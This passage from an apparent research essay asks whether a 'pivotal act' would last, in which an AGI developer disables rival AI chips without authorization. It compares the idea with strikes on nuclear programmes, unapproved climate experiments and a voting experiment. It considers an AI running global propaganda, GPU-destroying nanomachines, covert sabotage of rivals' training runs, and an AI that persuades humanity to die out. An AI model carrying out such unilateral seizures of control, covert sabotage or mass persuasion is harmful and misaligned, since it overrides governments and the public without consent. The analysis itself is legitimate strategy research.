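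OpenAI also promised something close to the opposite of a pivotal act. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. No rival visibly slowed down in response. This is slight evidence that intentions matter little, although outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI would keep the promise.

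The reply is most convincing for companies that are already racing. It is weaker for governments that have not yet started, and it does little to address the risk of sabotage, since a state that wants money and power can also want to destroy a laboratory that threatens to take them away.

### Separating fear from ambition

To test whether fear of a developer's intentions affects rivals, researchers could look for cases where rivals' beliefs about those intentions change but the developer's products, funding and technical lead do not. Those beliefs might change because a plan leaks or because inspectors confirm that the developer has abandoned one. If fear matters, a leak should lead rivals to shorten their safety tests and foreign governments to start their own projects, and a confirmation should have the opposite effects. If rivals race mainly for money and power, their pace should instead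 follow product launches and investment.

Researchers could get weaker evidence without waiting for a leak by giving many groups the same crisis and telling a randomly chosen half that the leading laboratory planned to disable all its rivals. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of groups that raced would require about 90 groups in each half, several times as many as have played *Intelligence Rising*. Some groups should consist of Chinese officials playing China. If the groups that knew of the plan raced and ordered sabotage no more often than the rest, Critch would have much less reason to worry about declared intentions. A rise of 20 points in the share that raced would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals race regardless of the leader's intentions.

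## Whether the result of an unauthorized act would last

If the imaginary developer disabled all of its rivals' AI chips overnight, the rivals would still know how to train AI, and factories could make more chips. A commenter on Critch's April 2022 post thought a team that did this would make an enemy of every government. The commenter also expected those governments to rebuild, and the world to be more inclined to race than before.

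Someone replied that melting the chips would not be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. Wentworth later wrote under a different post that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act". Another reader pointed out that Arbital counts emulating fifty researchers as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail. The definition matters less than how much time the act would buy and how dangerous the world would be afterwards.

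### How long the act would have to hold

Suppose the hazard rate is *h* per month without the act, and the act stops all dangerous work for *D* months, after which the rate is *kh*. Resentment and secrecy would push *k* above 1, while safety research done during the pause would push it below 1. Over *H* months, the risk is 1 − e^(−*hH*) without the act and 1 − e^(−*kh*(*H* − *D*)) with it, ignoring the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe. The act lowers the risk only if *k* is less than *H*/(*H* − *D*).

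With an invented hazard rate of 1 per cent a month and a two-year pause, the results are:

| Course | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No act | 45% | 70% |
| Act, then the same hazard rate | 30% | 62% |
| Act, then a rate half as high again | 42% | 76% |
| Act, then twice the rate | 51% | 85% |

If the danger returns at one and a half times its original level, the act looks worthwhile when judged after five years but harmful when judged after ten. A temporary pause therefore helps in the long run only if somebody uses the time well and the act doesn't leave the survivors much more reckless.

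A commenter with experience of building hardware and software thought that a cyberattack would delay the developer's rivals only briefly, because some would have networks with no outside connection and most would have offline backups and spare components. The developer would also have to reach every rival. The commenter noted that Stuxnet, probably the work of two states that knew their target exactly, destroyed perhaps 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges.

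The same commenter estimated that making a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks, from raw materials to finished product. If the factories survived, the first replacements could therefore arrive within six months, which is as long as the developer's original lead. Replacing every chip would take much longer, as would rebuilding the factories if the developer destroyed those too. But destroying the factories would also damage the supply of chips for hospitals, cars and telephones, and give many more people a reason to resist.

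### What the replies demand of the AI

Someone in the thread suggested that the team could avoid a war by using its AGI to produce propaganda. The person who raised the objection thought this was just another way of becoming the world's government. The hardware commenter doubted that a media campaign in the United States could shut down state research in China.

Persuasion on that scale would need an AI that understood officials and voters in dozens of countries well enough to keep changing their minds for years. In Arbital's example of the emulated researchers, the system's makers have stopped it from modelling human minds in any detail. A careful designer might well leave out this ability, which the propaganda plan requires. The developer's staff would also have to trust that the AI was not using its persuasive skill on them.

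Another suggestion was a lasting technical barrier, such as nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do almost nothing. The objector called this cute but expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Either the machines would then have to judge unfamiliar designs themselves, which would require an AI whose judgement stays good for decades, or the team would have to keep updating them, which would make it a permanent regulator of the world's computers.

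The hardware commenter also expected that building the first machines would take custom factories, billions of dollars and repeated failures, with waits of 12 to 15 weeks for ordinary components and a year for some others. The commenter thought technicians would talk and competitors would wonder what the factory was for. Someone replied by comparing nanotechnology to living things, which copy themselves from simple and abundant ingredients. The hardware commenter agreed that a machine able to copy itself would make the rest easy, but said people would still have to make the first one.

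A short pause could be enough if the developer worked fast during it. Arbital's fifty emulated researchers would get more than 800 years of work done in a month. The usual answer in the thread was that anyone able to emulate people would already have AI beyond human level, so the emulations would come too late. Even if they came in time, the researchers would still have to get a world that had just lost its computers to adopt their solution.

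Even a permanent halt might not give people enough time, according to a post on "internal time pressure". In one scenario, a man named Dave launches an AI that permanently stops every competing project. Internal pressures then force people to choose quickly what goals to give a much more powerful successor. One popular proposal is to add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them. Nobody has noticed that the resulting AI would gently persuade humanity to die out over a few dozen generations. The author supposes that the UN Security Council authorized Dave and that a global electorate will choose the goals, but says the argument doesn't depend on who gave permission. If so, authorization might make the halt easier to keep without making the next decision any safer.

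### Strikes on nuclear programmes

In the closest real cases, a government destroyed a rival's dangerous technology without international permission. Smaller examples come from climate research. The table compares all the cases on the same questions.

| What the actor did | Whose permission it lacked | What followed | How sure the causal claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | The Security Council, which condemned the raid | Iraq began a secret weapons programme | Fairly sure, though Iraq was also at war |
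| Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | The Security Council | Syria did not rebuild | Sure at first, less so after civil war began in 2011 |
| Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | The Security Council | Delay, lost inspections and a second war | Sure about inspections, too early for the rest |
| Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide over Mexico, 2022 | The Mexican government | Mexico announced a ban | Very sure |
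| Researchers sprayed sea salt in Alameda, California, 2024 | The city | The city stopped the tests | Very sure |

Osirak is the best-studied case of a strike that seems to have backfired. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

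Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspections, not to make plutonium for weapons. The reactor Israel destroyed was therefore less dangerous than Israel feared, and the raid made Iraq more determined to get nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* concludes that the raid achieved Israel's immediate aim but was arguably a strategic failure for its security in the region.

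The war with Iran makes the causal claim less certain, because Saddam Hussein might have wanted a bomb even without the Israeli raid. Iraq had invaded Iran nine months before the raid, and Iranian jets had already attacked Osirak once, causing minor damage. But the Iraqi evidence, and not just the order of events, ties the start of the weapons programme to the Israeli raid.

In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not replace the reactor. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request for a US strike because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or announced justification. But few leaders condemned Israel, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. An unauthorized act therefore does not always provoke a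 backlash, and other governments may quietly accept the result if they also feared the target.

The Belfer Center's brief suggests why the two cases differ. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again, especially if foreign suppliers back out. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have a greater stake in doing so. Countries between the two may give up or rebuild. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, not an established pattern.

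Leading AI developers are closer to the advanced end. Thousands of people know how to train large models, and they would still know how after a data centre was bombed. The hardware is more vulnerable than this knowledge, because the best chips depend on a few factories and even fewer makers of specialised machinery. But disabling existing chips would leave both the knowledge and the factories in place.

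### Iran since June 2025

Iran had far more knowledge and many more sites than Syria. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported in November 2025 that Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the strikes began that June, in theory enough for about ten bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found no sign of a systematic programme to build a weapon. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said afterwards that the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get a weapon, but that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild what it has lost.

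The attackers acted as if the first strikes had not solved the problem. President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, yet eight months later he and Israel went to war again, and Trump said the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. A former US official quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* said that Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal in the meantime. Missiles are easier to replace than enrichment plants, but the speed still suggests that destroyed equipment may soon be replaced if its owners know how to make it.

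The clearest lasting effect is that outsiders know less about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in November 2026 they still could not say where the highly enriched uranium was and had lost track of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material. Iran accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and argued that it need not submit to full monitoring while under threat. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant in September, but not into the other facilities.

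Iran's intentions are harder to judge. An Israeli attack killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei at the start of the 2026 war, and US intelligence agencies believe his son and successor, Mojtaba, is much more interested in a nuclear weapon than he was. Mint's *US-Iran war* adds that most of the intelligence about Mojtaba's views dates from before the war. In July, US officials thought Iran had made no significant move to restart its programme. But it had moved at least some centrifuges into a complex under a mountain, probably beyond the reach of conventional bombs. Mojtaba also has less authority than his father had, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba "More Interested" In Developing Nuclear Weapons Than His Father*, so his preferences may not decide whether Iran pursues a weapon.

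Bombing Iran has not made agreement easier either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports an assessment that Tehran was unlikely to soften its terms because of the strikes. The loss of inspections may be most relevant to the developer, because any later treaty on AI would depend on countries declaring their chips and letting inspectors count them. A government that had just lost its data centres to an American company would have good reason to hide the next ones, and a hidden project is harder for anyone to stop, with or without authorization.

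### Strikes that never happened

The reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar are famous because Israel bombed them. To learn whether strikes work, we also need to look at nuclear programmes that other countries considered bombing but left alone. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, describe a dataset that includes both kinds. Across 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, they found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

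The cases in Fuhrmann's survey allow a rough comparison. Attackers hit facilities serving Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which had nuclear weapons at the time or is known to have built any since. Governments also seriously considered striking Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea but held back, and all six had nuclear weapons or later acquired them.

Bombing's perfect record here doesn't show that bombing works, because governments usually attack when they expect to succeed. Iraq and Syria each had one main site and were far from a weapon, whereas American officials thought the consequences of a strike on China or North Korea would be too severe. Germany and Iraq were also defeated in wars that had other causes. The comparison would be useful only if the countries that were attacked and those that weren't had been about equally hard to stop.

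There is also a bias in the other direction. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which uses data from 1941 to 2000, suggests that countries are more likely to attack when they expect the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Such a target may also be more likely to try again to build nuclear weapons after a strike, so a defiant response could reflect the kind of government that gets bombed as much as the bombing itself. With so few cases, no statistical adjustment can remove both biases with much confidence.

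Our developer has to stop every serious project, not just the easy targets, including projects in countries that could do it great harm. The conditions that helped Israel are therefore mostly missing, as Fuhrmann and Kreps thought they were for Iran in 2012. Iran had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly, might have had secret sites, and had spread out its facilities, probably because it had learned from the earlier raids.

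The research also found that the strikes that delayed a bomb came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. For AI, this would mean that the best time to act is also the time when permission is hardest to get. Someone who favours acting alone could fairly cite this finding, though the delays were modest.

### Unapproved climate experiments

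In April 2022 Luke Iseman, who later founded the American company Make Sunsets, released two balloons in Baja California. They carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He asked no government or scientific body for approval, and had no instruments to check whether the balloons reached the stratosphere. Hardly anyone knew until a magazine reported it that December. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, and complained that the company had given no notice and obtained no consent.

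The cause of the ban is unusually clear, because the ministry named the flights in its announcement. The ban did not stop the company, which moved its launches to the United States and kept selling "cooling credits". It mainly affected other people who might have wanted to do more careful research in Mexico.

The Alameda test was more serious science. In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum, to study whether such particles could brighten clouds over the ocean. The museum had agreed, but the team had not sought the city's approval. City officials learned of the test from the press and halted it. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the test resume.

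A harmless act can therefore lose support because of how people found out about it. But asking first does not guarantee consent. Harvard researchers planned a balloon test in northern Sweden in 2021 that would have released no particles. They had an advisory committee, but the flight did not go ahead after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted it. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

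Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025, but the bans can't be blamed entirely on these episodes. Much of the support for them came from a belief in secret spraying from aircraft, which is much older than either test. Famous cases also make unapproved experiments seem more likely to provoke opposition than they are, because an experiment that annoys nobody seldom becomes well known. Neither test shows whether the result of an unauthorized act would last, because neither had a result of that kind. They show how authorities react to being bypassed when the stakes are so small that they can simply say no.

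### Whether a vote wins cooperation

Resentment of a rule and resentment of how it was imposed are hard to separate in historical cases, but a laboratory experiment can separate them. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had 276 Brown University students play a game in groups of four, with one partner at a time. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10, so defecting always earned more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48, so that a player whose partner cooperated would earn more by cooperating too.

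The computer then either followed the group's vote or ignored it and decided at random. The students learned which had happened and played ten more rounds. Because the experimenters knew how each student had voted, they could compare students who had the same preference, played under the same rule, and differed only in whether the group's vote or the computer had chosen it.

| First round after the vote, with the fine in force | Group's vote decided | Computer decided |
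|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

The 24-point difference among supporters is large, and chance would rarely produce it. But the vote had no immediate effect on opponents, who are the people an AI developer would most need to win over. In the middle rounds, opponents cooperated more in groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they were meeting supporters who cooperated. That effect had faded by the last few rounds.

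The fine also worked quite well when the computer imposed it, with 50 per cent of students cooperating, compared with 15 per cent when the computer decided against a fine. After adjusting for differences in how people voted, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and would have raised it by 36 points if imposed on the same people. On these figures, imposing a good rule without anyone's consent achieves almost three-quarters of the benefit of having the group choose it.

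The experiment probably overstates how well a rule imposed without authorization would last. The computer picked at random and had nothing to gain, whereas the developer would be a competitor that benefits from the rule it imposes. The fine was also automatic, so nobody could evade it or attack whoever collected it, and the students were risking only a few dollars.

A later reanalysis, *The Democracy Effect*, found the same effect in the 2010 data using a different statistical method, but it shares authors with the original study, so it isn't an independent check. The reanalysis found no such effect in another experiment, where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. A vote may therefore help mostly where people will cooperate only if they expect others to. This is true of an AI race, since no developer wants to be the only one that stops, which is a reason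 to think the 2010 result is relevant despite its small stakes.

Studies of public opinion on war also find that support from institutions matters. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that presidents' approval ratings rose by up to 9 points more after a use of force if the Security Council supported it. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention and varied which institutions backed it. An international endorsement increased support, especially among people with little confidence in the president. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz have since used survey experiments to examine why the Security Council's decisions influence the public.

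All of these studies measured what Americans thought of American force. They suggest that authorization would help a developer keep the support of its own country, and perhaps of allies, whose police and courts could otherwise shut it down the next day. They didn't test whether the people force is used against resist less when the Security Council has approved it. In 1990, a Security Council resolution did not get Iraq's government to leave Kuwait. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI, telling people that their country's data centres have been disabled and varying whether a company, a foreign government or a treaty body gave the order.

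### An actor that needs no cooperation

Someone who favours acting alone could object that a developer with an AI far beyond everyone else's could watch every laboratory and disable each new project as it started, whether or not anyone cooperated. Israel, by contrast, could destroy a reactor but could not stop Iraq from trying again. If the system is that powerful, we can learn little from bombing raids and student games about whether the result would last.

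MIRI's original strategy assumed a deliberately limited AGI, which was thought to be easier to align than one that could be trusted with everything. The person who raised the aftermath objection noted that an AI that could safely defeat every army and keep order afterwards did not seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one. The purpose of a pivotal act was to avoid having to solve alignment fully first.

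The developer therefore can't assume that its AI is both limited enough to trust and powerful enough to make consent unnecessary. If the AI is limited, the act ends and people respond to it, so the historical evidence applies fairly well. If the AI is overwhelmingly powerful, the result may last, but any flaw in the AI's goals may last too.

There may be a middle option, suggested in the 2022 thread, of breaking rivals' AI subtly, so that it never works and nothing else happens. A system that excelled at hacking but little else might do this without ruling anyone, and rivals who blamed their own engineers would have nobody to retaliate against. This seems to me the most promising reply to the aftermath objection, but secrecy is an unreliable way to sustain a result that must last for years.

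Developers whose training runs all failed would eventually share what they knew about the failures, and other developers with isolated networks might not have been affected. Once they found the cause, the developer would face the same governments as before and would also be accused of deceiving them.

### Evidence on rebuilding and consent

Events in Iran will provide some of the evidence that is still lacking. If inspectors return and find the missing uranium untouched, and Iran has still not tried to build a weapon several years from now, people who expect force to backfire should become less confident. If Iran instead builds a bomb from that uranium, that would be strong evidence against the idea that destroying equipment ends a danger. The evidence would not be conclusive, because Iran already had the uranium before anyone attacked.

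Chip makers and data-centre operators could estimate how long recovery would take by planning for the sudden loss of all their AI chips, first with the factories intact and then without them. If recovery would take five years even with a determined effort, the developer might gain enough time for safety research, and critics would have to rely more on the other dangers of acting. If large training runs could resume within a year, supporters would have to explain what the developer would do once they resumed.

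Researchers could also repeat the voting experiment with a rival player who imposes the fine and profits from it, and let the other players pay to evade it. In a survey, they could describe the same shutdown of AI chips to engineers and officials in several countries, vary only who had authorized it, and ask whether the respondents would help to rebuild. Detecting a fall from 70 to 58 per cent in the share willing to help would take about 250 people in each group. If Chinese engineers were as willing to help after a treaty body's decision as after a company's attack, authorization would be increasing cooperation much less than its supporters expect.
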